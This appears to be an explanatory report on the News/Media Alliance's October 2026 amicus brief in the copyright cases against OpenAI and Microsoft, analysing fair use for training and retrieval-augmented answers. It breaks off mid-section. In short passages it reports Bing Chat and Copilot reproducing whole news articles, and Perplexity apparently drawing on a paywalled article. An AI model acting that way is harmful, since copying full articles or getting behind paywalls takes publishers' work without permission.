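# The News/Media Alliance brief against OpenAI and Microsoft: is answering from retrieved news articles fair use?

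## The lawsuits, the motions and the legal terms needed to judge the brief

On October 30, 2026, the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of about 2,000 American news and magazine publishers, filed a brief in the copyright litigation that authors and news organizations have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Microsoft offers a similar assistant called Copilot. The National Press Photographers Association, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and the National Newspaper Association, which represents community newspapers, also signed the brief. None of the four is a party to the case. They wrote to support the publishers who are suing and to persuade the judge that the two companies needed permission to copy news articles.

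The companies reply that they needed no license because of fair use, a defense in US law that allows some unlicensed copying. Two different activities are at issue. The first is training, in which a company adjusts a model's parameters using a huge body of text, including news articles, before anyone uses the model. The second is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot can respond to a user's question by searching the web, fetching pages and writing an answer from what it finds. OpenAI's lawyers call their company's version Browse, and Microsoft calls its version grounding. A judge could find that training is fair use and RAG is not, or the reverse.

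### From separate lawsuits to one judge

The Authors Guild, an advocacy organization for writers, sued OpenAI on September 19, 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27 that year. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the Journal of the Copyright Society, lists both suits in a series of similar complaints against AI companies. For some months the Times was the only major newspaper to sue. Then, on April 30, 2024, eight papers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital filed their own suit. Axios's report on that suit, *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024), noted that other news organizations, including the Financial Times and the Associated Press, had sold licenses instead.

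In April 2025 a federal panel combined a dozen such cases and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In this arrangement, called a multidistrict litigation, one judge handles the pretrial work for similar federal lawsuits. New suits have kept coming. The copyright blog Copyhype (2026) reported that nearly 400 local newspapers brought one in June 2026.

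Five publisher groups, which the court papers call the News Plaintiffs, filed the September 2026 motions on the news side. The trade site PPC Land describes them using their own brief. The New York Times Company employs about 6,000 people, more than half of them in the newsroom. The Daily News Plaintiffs are the eight Alden papers, including the Chicago Tribune, the Denver Post and the New York Daily News. Ziff Davis publishes CNET, PCMag, IGN and Mashable. The Center for Investigative Reporting operates Mother Jones and Reveal, and the fifth plaintiff is The Intercept. They do not all make money in the same way, so a judge may learn little about one plaintiff from evidence about another's readers or revenue.

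Together the publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works. The Times asserts rights in 6,030,928 of these, published from 1928 to 2024. OpenAI disputes how many of the works it used. By its reading, the publishers' own experts place only 6.3 million of them in the training data.

### What each side wants the judge to rule

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the News Plaintiffs all moved for summary judgment. The authors suing over books did the same in their case. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, and a judge can grant it only where the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters to the outcome. For example, OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) states that some of the web pages in its training data contained news articles, so a jury doesn't need to decide that. But if the outcome depends on whether publishers have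 lost readers to chatbots, and a reasonable juror could believe either side's economist, the question should go to trial.

When both sides move for summary judgment, the judge considers each motion separately and reads the disputed evidence in favor of the side opposing that motion, so he can deny both. He also has some room to decide fair use himself, because the Supreme Court treats the final weighing as a question of law once the facts are settled.

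The requests, as PPC Land sets them out, overlap only in part:

| Who is asking | On training | On answers from retrieved pages | On other points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fair use | Browse is fair use; publishers that had not yet blocked it had given an implied license | The claim about removed copyright notices fails |
| Microsoft | Judgment in its favor | Judgment in its favor | Its motion covers every claim against it in the Times and Daily News complaints |
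| News Plaintiffs | OpenAI and Microsoft infringed, and fair use does not excuse them | Microsoft infringed, and fair use does not excuse it | Partial judgment on the copyright-notice claim; damages for each article |

An implied license is permission that a court infers from a copyright owner's conduct. The claim about notices comes from a separate statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing information that identifies a work's owner. The publishers also seek judgment on how the companies acquired the articles, and on another category of copying whose description is blacked out in the public version of their brief.

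The Times and the Daily News papers ask for judgment only on works where at least 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They would leave anything less similar to a jury. Their point about damages could greatly change the amount owed. The statutory minimum is ordinarily $750 per infringed work, which comes to $750 million for a million articles. If the law counts a day's newspaper as a single work, that total is divided by roughly the number of articles in an issue.

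The publishers have requested a ruling on retrieved answers against Microsoft alone. They say the issue is not yet ripe against OpenAI because Stein must first resolve a pending motion for sanctions. OpenAI has nevertheless asked him to declare Browse lawful. He can grant or deny that request in this round, but a judgment that OpenAI is liable for Browse would ordinarily have to wait.

On October 23, each side filed its response to the other's motion. The publishers' response was 76 pages long (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026), and OpenAI's was 37 (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). Outsiders had until October 30 to file their own briefs. In *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Albanese (2026) expected the parties to file their last briefs on November 6, with oral argument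 to follow on a date chosen by Stein.

Filings in the authors' case continued for longer than that. Microsoft filed one on November 23, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). A day later, in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), the Authors Guild announced that briefing in its case was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing. As of early December, there was no public sign of a hearing date or a ruling in either the book or the news cases. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, published in September, Axios had expected Stein to decide within months whether all or part of the Times case should go to trial in 2027.

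### The four factors

Congress wrote four factors into the Copyright Act for judges to weigh together. None of them settles a case alone.

The first fair use factor is the purpose and character of the use. Courts call a use transformative when its purpose or character differs from the original's. For example, a critic who quotes a paragraph of a novel to find fault with it has a different purpose from the novelist, but a magazine that prints the same paragraph for its readers' enjoyment does not.

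Under the second factor, the nature of the copied work, a poem gets stronger protection than a list of results. OpenAI has picked its examples with this in mind. PPC Land found that they include sports scores from July 13, 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. Most journalism falls between a poem and a schedule, because copyright protects the writer's way of telling the facts but not the facts themselves.

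The third factor is how much of the work the copier took. A student who photocopies two pages of a textbook has a stronger fair use claim than one who photocopies all of it. But copying a whole work can be fair if the purpose requires it. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, allowed Google to scan entire books for a search tool that showed users only snippets.

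The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original. If students share the photocopied textbook instead of buying the original, the copies have replaced sales, which lawyers call market substitution. A harsh review can also reduce a book's sales, but that loss does not count because the review is not a substitute for the book.

### Warhol and the need for a justification

Much of the argument over the first factor goes back to the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince, and Andy Warhol made silkscreen portraits from her photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the portraits to Condé Nast for a magazine cover, and Goldsmith received nothing. According to Law360's *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training*, the Court found that the silkscreen was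 not fair use, however transformative it was, because it shared the photograph's commercial purpose of magazine publishing.

That is a little broader than the justices' decision. They ruled only on the first factor, and only on the foundation's sale of that one license. They did not say whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portrait. Under their rule, when a copy serves much the same purpose as the original and the use is commercial, the first factor will probably count against the copier unless there is some further justification for the copying. A new style or meaning is not enough. A parodist usually has a justification, because a parody has to borrow from its target for people to recognize the joke.

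Because the Court judged a particular use of the picture separately from its creation, training and RAG each need their own analysis in the OpenAI litigation, and a good reason for one will not automatically justify the other. The parties also have to argue about whether the use was necessary, as well as whether it was new. According to PayAuthors' summary of their October filing, the publishers say the companies had no justification, because the companies' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalize without news articles. OpenAI's lawyers defend training by relying on a 2025 Second Circuit decision that accepts a justification where the copier "rendered a valuable service to the public" without giving the public access to the copy. It is much less obvious that this argument applies to a system that fetches an article to answer a question about its contents.

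### Who has to prove what

Fair use is an affirmative defense, so the party that copied must prove it. The parties disagree most about what this means for the fourth factor. The News Plaintiffs say they need not show that they lost anything, and that OpenAI and Microsoft must show the absence of harm to existing or potential markets. Precedent supports them. In 2021, in an earlier stage of the Warhol case, the Second Circuit put on the copier the ultimate burden of proving that a copy does not compete in the relevant market, and Stein must follow that court.

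This weakens one of OpenAI's complaints, that the publishers have offered no empirical analysis showing that ChatGPT reduced traffic to their sites. Missing evidence on the publishers' side does not by itself prove OpenAI's defense. But OpenAI also has an economist's study that found no such effect, and if Stein finds it convincing and unrebutted, the burden of proof will not help the publishers much.

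He has less guidance on AI itself. OpenAI cites two 2025 decisions by federal judges in California, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which both found training to be fair use. They do not bind a judge in New York. Axios reported that the Times also considers them irrelevant, because the authors in those cases had not shown that the models' output competed with their books.

### The friends of the court

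An amicus brief, from the Latin for "friend of the court", is a written argument to inform the judge from someone who is not a party to the case. The writer needs the court's permission to file one, and the judge may use the argument or ignore it. Hendrix reports that on November 6 Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs.

Albanese counted 52 amicus briefs by the October 30 deadline: 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, also counted 52. Harfield (2026), writing for the group in *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs*, claimed that a majority supported the plaintiffs. By Albanese's count, the plaintiffs had the support of exactly half of all the briefs, and a majority only of the 44 that took a side.

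The plaintiffs' supporters are mostly people and organizations that make their living from copyright. Besides the Alliance, they include the Association of American Publishers, the record industry's trade body, the actors' and screenwriters' unions, and the filmmaker Ken Burns. The economist Joseph Stiglitz also joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. OpenAI and Microsoft are supported by the technology trade associations, the investment firm Khosla Ventures, and the image and video generation companies Midjourney and Runway. They also have the support of library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which have defended fair use since long before chatbots existed.

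The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft on training. On September 1 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which the law professor Matthew Sag describes as "basically the government equivalent of an amicus brief", except that the government can file one without asking permission. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that this appears to be the first time the government has intervened in the AI training cases, and that such a brief has advisory rather than legal weight.

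An amicus brief listed as supporting neither party can still favor one side. Hendrix lists Sag's own brief that way, but the first heading of Sag (2026), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls the defendants' purpose "highly transformative", and OpenAI included Sag among the 20 supporters it quoted on its website on October 30. Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that OpenAI's selection left out the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, which also filed in support of neither party. The foundation told Stein that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

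## What the News/Media Alliance brief argues

The Alliance announced its brief on the morning of the filing. In the announcement, available from Editor and Publisher as *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI*, the Alliance said that publishers are suing over the unlicensed use of their articles, both for training and for "real-time AI answers". The brief sides with the publishers on both. This description of the October brief is based on that announcement and press reports, not on the text of the filing.

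Press reports on the brief are short. Fischer (2026) wrote in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* that the Alliance and other journalism groups emphasized the financial sustainability of their industry. She also noted that many of the briefs filed that week argued against giving AI companies a broad exemption from licensing. This fits what the Alliance has said for years. It has asked AI companies to pay for news, not to stop using it.

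As a friend of the court, the Alliance cannot ask for a judgment of its own and can only support the News Plaintiffs. According to PayAuthors, the News Plaintiffs also deny that they gave the companies an implied license. Even if Stein agreed with the Alliance on every point, he would not yet hold OpenAI liable for Browse, because the publishers' motion on retrieved answers is only against Microsoft.

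The Alliance's earlier filings, which go back to 2023, are the best public sources for the legal reasoning behind its position. They are a good guide to what the Alliance thinks, but not evidence of what it told Stein. In October it wrote with three other organizations, about different defendants, and after several courts had ruled on AI training.

### What each signatory has at stake

The Alliance's members range from the largest news and magazine companies to papers that cover a single neighborhood. Fortune (2023) named the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal among its key members. Stein can learn from a trade group that supports a member's lawsuit, but he has little reason to treat it as independent.

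The large publishers could lose license fees as well as readers. In a brief in another case, the News/Media Alliance (2025) cited press reports that Amazon would pay the Times at least $20 million a year and that News Corp's deal with OpenAI was worth over $250 million. If Stein rules that copying articles is fair use, AI companies will have less reason to renew such deals at the same price. They might still pay for things copyright law does not give them, like a reliable feed or access to paywalled articles.

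The Alliance has its own interest in licensing. In March 2025 it announced a partnership with ProRata, whose AI search engine, Gist.ai, answers questions from licensed publications. A company that pays for its sources will struggle against competitors that can retrieve the same articles for free.

The National Newspaper Association's community papers depend on the same laws but have less bargaining power. Most of the deals the Alliance cited in 2025 were with national or international companies, such as Condé Nast, Axel Springer and Reuters. OpenAI seems unlikely to negotiate separately with thousands of weekly papers. A ruling that OpenAI and Microsoft need permission might do little for these papers unless someone sells licenses on behalf of many publishers at once, an approach the Alliance has also supported.

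Two other groups filed briefs about local news, separate from the News/Media Alliance's. America's Newspapers filed on October 30 to describe the stakes for local papers, according to Editor and Publisher's *America's Newspapers files amicus brief in OpenAI and Microsoft copyright litigation*. A coalition of local publishers, unions and advocacy groups argued that AI companies' unpaid use of news threatens community journalism, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026).

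Photographers have a less direct stake in written answers. A chatbot's summary of an article about a flood does not replace the photograph of the flood, but a reader satisfied with the summary never sees the photograph, and a paper with fewer readers has less money to commission new photographs. Freelance photographers often keep the copyright in their pictures and earn money each time they license them. Lynn Goldsmith's case against the Warhol Foundation was about this kind of income.

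Unlike the other publishers, ProPublica gives its journalism away. It has no paywall, lives mainly on donations, and has long let other outlets republish many of its stories for free if they give credit and meet its other conditions. It cannot easily complain of lost subscriptions, but it can complain that a reader who gets its findings from a chatbot may not learn who did the reporting, and so may never donate. To show how expensive such reporting is, the Alliance's 2025 brief cited a ProPublica investigation into the dangers of acetaminophen that cost an estimated $750,000.

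### The first argument was about training

The Alliance published its first long argument, a 77-page white paper, on October 31, 2023, before any major newspaper had sued. According to Fortune, the Alliance argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard relied heavily on news articles for training, which made them capable of producing nearly identical text. In the Alliance's argument, developers copy articles to extract their expression, the models then contain or can reproduce those copies, and the developers sell the models' output, which competes with the articles.

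When the Times sued two months later, the Alliance's president, Danielle Coffey, also raised competition, saying in an Alliance statement that OpenAI and Microsoft were "competing with the very industry they are benefiting from". She added that journalism and generative AI could complement each other if the companies took a collaborative approach.

The second step is the weak point in this argument. A model might learn a great deal from an article without reproducing any of it, and the publisher would then have to explain how the output replaces that particular article. RAG let the Alliance avoid this problem, because a system that has just fetched an article to answer a question is obviously connected to it.

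### The 2024 appendix on RAG

On April 29, 2024, the Alliance's general counsel, Regan Smith, and a consultant met with US Copyright Office officials by video. Four days later the Alliance sent the Office a letter, *Summary of ex parte meeting regarding Docket No. 2023-6* (2024), with two appendices. The first is a ten-page argument that RAG poses risks to publishers beyond those of training.

The brief's argument starts with a flowchart that shows a system adding retrieved material to the user's question before the model writes an answer. The material may come from a company's private files or the public web. Developers add it to make answers more accurate and current, so the Alliance reasoned that they would want the most reliable sources, including news publishers.

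RAG differs from training mainly in how much it depends on individual articles. A model can learn how English sentences work from almost any large collection of articles, so no single article matters much. But if a user asks what the mayor said last night, the system needs an article that reports it, and perhaps only one newspaper sent a reporter. RAG makes that article valuable to the AI company when it is most valuable to its publisher.

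To show the effect on readers, the Alliance included screenshots from the previous two weeks. They showed answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral without retrieval, and from Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Meta AI with it. In one screenshot, Copilot described a trend in luxury handbags, and the Alliance pointed to a Marie Claire article from April 19. In another, Perplexity referred to a paywalled Wall Street Journal article from April 24 about the head of NPR. The Alliance told the Office that these products "can sometimes go behind publisher paywalls".

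The examples prove less than the Alliance wanted. If Perplexity had the contents of a paywalled article, it may have got past the paywall, or it may have found a free article on another site that described the first one. A third example, which compared Copilot's suggestions for brunch in Washington with those of the food site Eater, arguably hurts the Alliance's case. None of Copilot's suggestions were in Eater's recent article on new brunches, only two were in its list of 18 essential ones, and Copilot did not link to Eater. This looks more like a failure to use Eater's article than a copy of it. Eater might reasonably object to a chatbot misreporting its advice, but copyright law is not the obvious remedy.

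The Alliance then turned to lost revenue. It cited an estimate that Google's Search Generative Experience, an early version of its AI answers in search, could reduce publishers' traffic from unpaid search results by up to 60 percent and cost the industry up to $2 billion a year in advertising. Both figures were the upper ends of a forecast made when the feature was still an experiment. They also concerned Google, which has a far larger share of web searches than OpenAI or Microsoft. ChatGPT and Copilot could plausibly reduce publishers' traffic in the same way, but estimating the size of that effect requires evidence about those products.

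The Alliance also argued that publishers could not realistically refuse. Google let them withhold their pages from some of its AI products, but apparently not from the AI answers in search. To avoid those, a publisher had to block Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google's ordinary search results, and so lose the readers that Google search sent it. This matters in the current litigation because OpenAI says that publishers who had not blocked Browse had given it an implied license. But the 2024 argument depends on one company using the same crawler for search results and AI answers. It applies more naturally to Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing, than to OpenAI, if a publisher could block OpenAI's crawlers without affecting its Google results.

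The Alliance argued that courts "can and should" analyze retrieval separately from training, because a RAG system takes particular expression from particular sites to answer a particular question. It said that the system's complexity does not change what happens to the article, and that RAG products that use articles this way without a license are "mere Rube Goldberg machines" for infringement.

The Alliance also argued against applying the 2015 decision that let Google scan books for a search tool, the precedent OpenAI and Microsoft would most like to use. It argued that Google Books showed researchers where to look, and that the court approved it because of strict limits on what users could see. A RAG answer, it said, gives users the content itself and leaves them little reason to go to the source. The Alliance preferred two other New York cases. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013),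 a judge rejected the fair use defense of a service that sent its clients excerpts from news stories. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit rejected the same defense from a service that let its clients search for and watch clips of television news.

Both comparisons help the publishers, and Stein has to follow the TVEyes decision. But Meltwater and TVEyes gave their clients exact copies of parts of the news, while a chatbot usually writes its own sentences. The Alliance responds to this difference in its second appendix, a list of cases. One is *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), in which the Second Circuit held that a biographer had used J. D. Salinger's protected expression "whether it has been quoted verbatim or only paraphrased". The other leading case is *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which a magazine published excerpts from President Ford's memoirs before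 the book came out.

These cases establish that new wording is not a complete defense. They are less useful for deciding how much of a news article someone can summarize. Salinger's letters and Ford's memoirs were unpublished, and this counted heavily against the copiers. The articles that chatbots retrieve are already published and contain many facts that nobody owns.

The Alliance's quotation from *Harper & Row* also includes the Supreme Court's statement that the burden shifts to the infringer once the copyright owner shows "with reasonable probability" that the infringement caused a loss of revenue. That is more than the News Plaintiffs now accept they must show. If Stein wants some sign of a causal connection, despite the Second Circuit's later decision in the Warhol case, he can find support in the Alliance's own list.

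### How the Alliance extended the argument

The Alliance began making its argument about RAG in court on May 9, 2025, when it filed a brief in the government's antitrust case against Google. According to its own summary, the Alliance argued that Google's monopoly gave it an unfair advantage because other search engines and AI search companies must negotiate for access to publishers' content. This is a little hard to reconcile with the complaint that OpenAI and Microsoft used the content without permission. Perhaps the Alliance meant that competitors need a license to operate lawfully, or that some of them were buying licenses. Either is compatible with the complaint, but the second would make licensing look more like a business choice than a legal duty.

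The Copyright Office released a draft report on generative AI that same month, covering both retrieval and training. The News/Media Alliance welcomed the report and praised its recognition that differences in technology and use can affect who is liable.

The Alliance's longest court argument is in its brief of November 26, 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had copied more than 2,000 headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, to build a competing research tool. A judge in Delaware had ruled that this was not fair use, and the Alliance asked the federal appeals court to agree. Although the case did not involve retrieving news, the Alliance warned that AI companies would take a victory for Ross as permission to copy news too, and said that the spread of RAG magnified its members' concerns.

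The Alliance explained more clearly than in 2024 why AI companies need current articles. A model's training ends on a certain date, so it cannot answer accurately about later events unless the company obtains newer sources. The Alliance said that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) solves this problem by copying current news from publishers' sites and delivering it to the company's own users. Readers then leave the publishers' sites, it argued, which depend on subscriptions or advertising.

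The brief also put much more weight on licensing. The Alliance had counted over 100 licenses between copyright holders and AI developers, and argued that a ruling for fair use would destroy this growing market. The count is useful evidence that companies can negotiate such deals, even though OpenAI and others, as Fischer notes, have called them too cumbersome. But it covers all kinds of copyright holders, so it doesn't show how many news publishers have licenses. It also doesn't separate licenses for training from licenses for retrieval, and Stein may need to know whether each market exists.

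One legal claim in the Alliance's brief goes too far. The brief describes the core principle of the Warhol decision as a rule that copying a work to compete in its owner's market is incompatible with fair use. The Supreme Court did give more weight to whether a use competes with the original's purpose, but its ruling was narrow, and a copier who competes does not automatically lose.

The Alliance also concedes a point that OpenAI could use, writing that anyone "is free to write an original account of the facts". A rival reporter may read a Times article and then write about the same events. If a chatbot uses only the facts from an article, OpenAI can say that the chatbot does the same thing faster. The publishers' best response is that the system has to copy the article to process it, whereas a reporter only reads it. They can also argue that a chatbot's answer often follows the article's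 selection and order of points, which copyright can protect.

The Alliance's next two briefs were about training. In March 2026 it joined the Association of American Publishers (AAP), the Authors Guild and STM, an association of scientific and medical publishers, in supporting music companies suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The joint brief's argument begins with how unauthorized AI uses interfere with copyright owners (AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild, 2026). According to Publishers Weekly (2026), its main point is that copyright law does not let Anthropic systematically copy human work without permission.

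On August 27, 2026, the Alliance, the AAP and STM filed another brief, in a case about the use of books to train MosaicML's AI models. They argued that the defendants copied books for their expression, for the same purpose as the originals, and made products that replace them. According to the News/Media Alliance, they also addressed the Supreme Court's demand for a justification in the Warhol case, finding no compelling one for "using expressive content to generate expressive content".

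That phrase suits novels and songs better than news. Someone who asks a chatbot for a love song wants expression, while someone who asks whether the school board approved the budget wants a fact, and a bare yes or no would do just as well. The publishers can still argue that the system had to copy a reporter's expression to find the fact, but then they are objecting to the copying itself rather than to a product that competes with the reporter's style. The argument from August is much stronger for longer answers, which may retell an article's explanation or analysis.

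### The claims to test

Together these documents make seven claims. The note after each claim distinguishes what can be attributed to the October brief, based on press accounts and the announcement, from what the Alliance wrote earlier.

1. **Training a model on news articles without permission is not fair use.** The October brief supports the publishers on this, and the Alliance has argued it since the 2023 white paper.

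2. **Retrieval involves copying of its own, which a judge should analyze separately from training.** The October announcement mentions both activities. The argument for separating them comes from the 2024 appendix.

3. **An answer built from retrieved articles serves the same purpose as the articles, even if the model changes the wording.** This comes from the 2024 appendix and the Ross brief. It is weakest for short factual answers.

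4. **Such answers keep readers away from publishers' sites and reduce their revenue.** The Alliance argued this in 2024 and 2025. Its numbers in 2024 were a forecast about Google, so they cannot establish what ChatGPT or Copilot has done.

5. **AI companies can buy licenses, and free copying would destroy that market.** The Alliance developed this in the Ross and Mosaic briefs, and Fischer found the demand for licensing in many of the October briefs. There is a risk of circularity, because a publisher is entitled to a license fee only if the use needs a license.

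6. **Publishers could not refuse retrieval without losing search traffic.** This is from the 2024 appendix and was about Google. To defeat OpenAI's claim of an implied license, the publishers need evidence about the choices that OpenAI gave them.

7. **Less revenue for publishers means less journalism.** Fischer's account ties this concern directly to the October briefs, and it is probably what unites the four signatories. It may influence how Stein sees the public interest. But the fourth factor is about the market for the copied works, and a newspaper can be in financial trouble for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots.

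## Which copies are made when a chatbot answers from the live web

The Alliance's claim that retrieval itself involves copying depends on engineering as much as law. To test it, Stein needs a list of the copies that OpenAI and Microsoft make when their chatbots answer from the web, most of which users never see. Storing an article on a company's server can legally count as copying even if no customer ever visits that server, so an answer that repeats none of a reporter's sentences may still have required several copies of the story.

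According to PPC Land, the News Plaintiffs divide the copying into acquisition, training, grounding, outputs and a fifth category that is redacted. Only grounding and outputs concern live answers. "Grounding" covers several acts by two companies, some of which involve far more text than others.

None of these acts changes the model's parameters, so if someone else asks the same question later, the system has to find the article again or use a copy it kept.

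### The copy in the search index

A search engine uses a program called a crawler to collect web pages in advance and stores them in an index, because it can't go through the whole web each time someone types a query. Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, collects pages for Bing's index. Copilot uses Bing as its search engine, and Browse has also used it.

Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the book authors' case, says that web search requires "full-text copies of the entire internet", made continuously and stored for quick retrieval. That is an exaggeration, because many websites block crawlers, but it supports the point that a search index can contain whole articles even though people who use the search engine see only a headline and a line or two. Microsoft mentions this copying because the law has long treated it as fair use when the purpose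 is search.

In its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), The New York Times says it lets search engines index its articles so that they will send readers to its website. It objects to Microsoft using the same copies to write answers that give those readers less reason to visit. The largest copy, the search index, therefore usually exists before anyone asks a chatbot a question.

### How Browse builds an answer

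ChatGPT could not look anything up when OpenAI released it in November 2022. OpenAI added web browsing early the next year, at first calling it Browse with Bing. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains the process using the example of a user who asks "when does MoMA open today". The system turns this question into a search query and adds context, such as the city and the date.

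ChatGPT then sends the query to Bing, which returns links with short snippets of text. It selects the results that seem relevant and requests those pages from their websites. Browse picks out a limited excerpt from each page. The model uses excerpts from several pages to write an answer with links to the sources. OpenAI says that users do not see the excerpts and that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in its response.

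Browse has to receive a page before it can choose an excerpt from it. If the website returns the full article, OpenAI has copied the full article, however little of it reaches the model. OpenAI says that Browse uses no more of an article than it reasonably needs, and points to the limited excerpt. The size of the excerpt still matters to fair use, because courts also consider how much of a work the public can see, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI copied.

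OpenAI compares Browse to a person looking something up. The comparison fits the order of the steps and some of the copying, since an ordinary web browser has to copy a page onto the reader's computer to display it. But a person who uses Browse sees OpenAI's answer and may never open the publisher's own page, with its advertisements and subscription offers.

The motion includes a real exchange from September 26, 2024, in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. OpenAI chose a question with a short factual answer, which Browse can give while relying very little on any article's wording. If the user had asked why a city's evacuation plan had failed, a good answer might have needed to use much more of one newspaper's investigation.

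In 2024 OpenAI added its own crawler for Browse, OAI-SearchBot. If this crawler collects pages before users ask about them, OpenAI may have stored copies that the account centered on Bing does not include. Stein may therefore need to know when each alleged copy was made as well as which article it came from.

### How Copilot uses the Bing index

The order of steps in Microsoft's grounding is not very controversial. The Times, citing a Microsoft blog post, describes four steps: the system receives a question, retrieves relevant documents, combines them with the question and gives the result to a language model, which writes the answer. Daily News' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the process in almost the same words and calls it retrieval-augmented generation.

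Copilot differs from Browse mainly in where it can get the article. OpenAI has relied on another company's search results and then requested the pages it wanted. Microsoft owns Bing's index, so it may already have the text when a user asks a question. Both complaints allege that the answers come from copies stored in that index.

The Times is not entirely consistent about this. Elsewhere in its complaint, it says that grounding involves copying its articles "from the internet" after the user has entered a prompt. Both descriptions could be true, because the complaint covers Browse as well as Bing Chat, as Copilot was then called. If Microsoft reuses copies it collected for search instead of fetching new ones for each Copilot answer, the publishers have fewer new copies to complain about, and their argument depends more on what Microsoft did with the old ones.

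The complaints also include examples of copies that users could see. In one, Bing Chat reproduced a long passage from an October 2023 Times article about what Hamas knew of Israel's military. The training data for OpenAI's latest model at the time ended in April 2023, so the chatbot must have retrieved the passage. In an example from the Daily News complaint, dated March 22, 2024, Copilot gave the entire text of an article that the Chicago Tribune had put online a day earlier. Another answer contained nearly all of a New York Daily News story about the Yankees' schedule and an eclipse.

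These examples are good evidence that retrieval could deliver whole articles to users and that Microsoft's safeguards at the time did not always prevent it. Because the publishers collected them for a lawsuit, they are a poor guide to how often this happened, and the products have changed since 2023 and 2024. The examples also provide no evidence about Browse, which has its own limits on quoting.

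### One question about a council vote

Suppose a town council votes on Tuesday night to close the Elm Street library. A reporter from the local newspaper attends, and the paper posts a 700-word article on its website by midnight. On Wednesday morning, a resident asks ChatGPT whether the library is closing. The table traces the article through Browse, using invented word counts.

| Step | Who copies | How much of the article | How long the system needs the copy | What the resident sees |
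|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's crawler visits the newspaper's site overnight | Microsoft | All 700 words | For as long as Bing lists the page | Nothing |
| ChatGPT writes a search query | Nobody | None | Not applicable | Perhaps a notice that it is searching |
| Bing returns ten results | OpenAI receives a snippet from Microsoft | 30 words | Until ChatGPT has chosen which pages to open | Nothing |
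| ChatGPT requests the article | OpenAI | All 700 words, if the site sends them | Until Browse has selected an excerpt | Nothing |
| Browse selects an excerpt | OpenAI | 120 words | While the model writes, and perhaps for follow-up questions | Nothing |
| The model writes its answer | OpenAI | Possibly only the facts | For as long as OpenAI stores the chat | A 50-word answer and a link |

The table shows how long the software needs each copy, but a company may keep copies longer. OpenAI could discard the newspaper's page as soon as it has the excerpt, or store it in case another resident asks about the library that afternoon. Stored pages would begin to resemble a small news archive, and OpenAI would find it harder to describe the copy as a brief step in answering one person's question.

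How long OpenAI keeps the answer has depended partly on this litigation. An earlier court order made the company save chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty for new logs from September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the earlier order.

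The newspaper can also change the table by using a paywall. Its website may then send only the first paragraph, so OpenAI copies only that. The council's official minutes would avoid these problems, but they might not appear for weeks. On Wednesday morning, the newspaper's article is probably the only source available to the system.

If the resident asks Copilot instead, Microsoft may not need to request the article from the newspaper's website, because the article is already in Microsoft's index. Microsoft would still have to select the relevant text and give it to the model. The newspaper's server can record a visit from OpenAI's software when Browse is used, but with Copilot it may record only bingbot's visit on Tuesday night. That visit would look the same if Microsoft had wanted the page just for ordinary search results, so the newspaper might not be able to tell that its article had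 been used in an answer.

The final answer, in the last row, is the hardest to classify. If it reports that the council voted 5–2 to close the library in June, it probably uses only facts from the article. If it also repeats the reporter's description of a retired librarian weeping in the front row, it may use some of the reporter's expression. The earlier copies exist whether or not the final answer is a copy in the legal sense.

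### What the 96 percent figure measures

OpenAI replies that in over 96 percent of the instances in which the publishers say Browse copied their work, it received only a Bing search result with a short snippet. It says it used these snippets to decide which results were relevant and did not request the pages.

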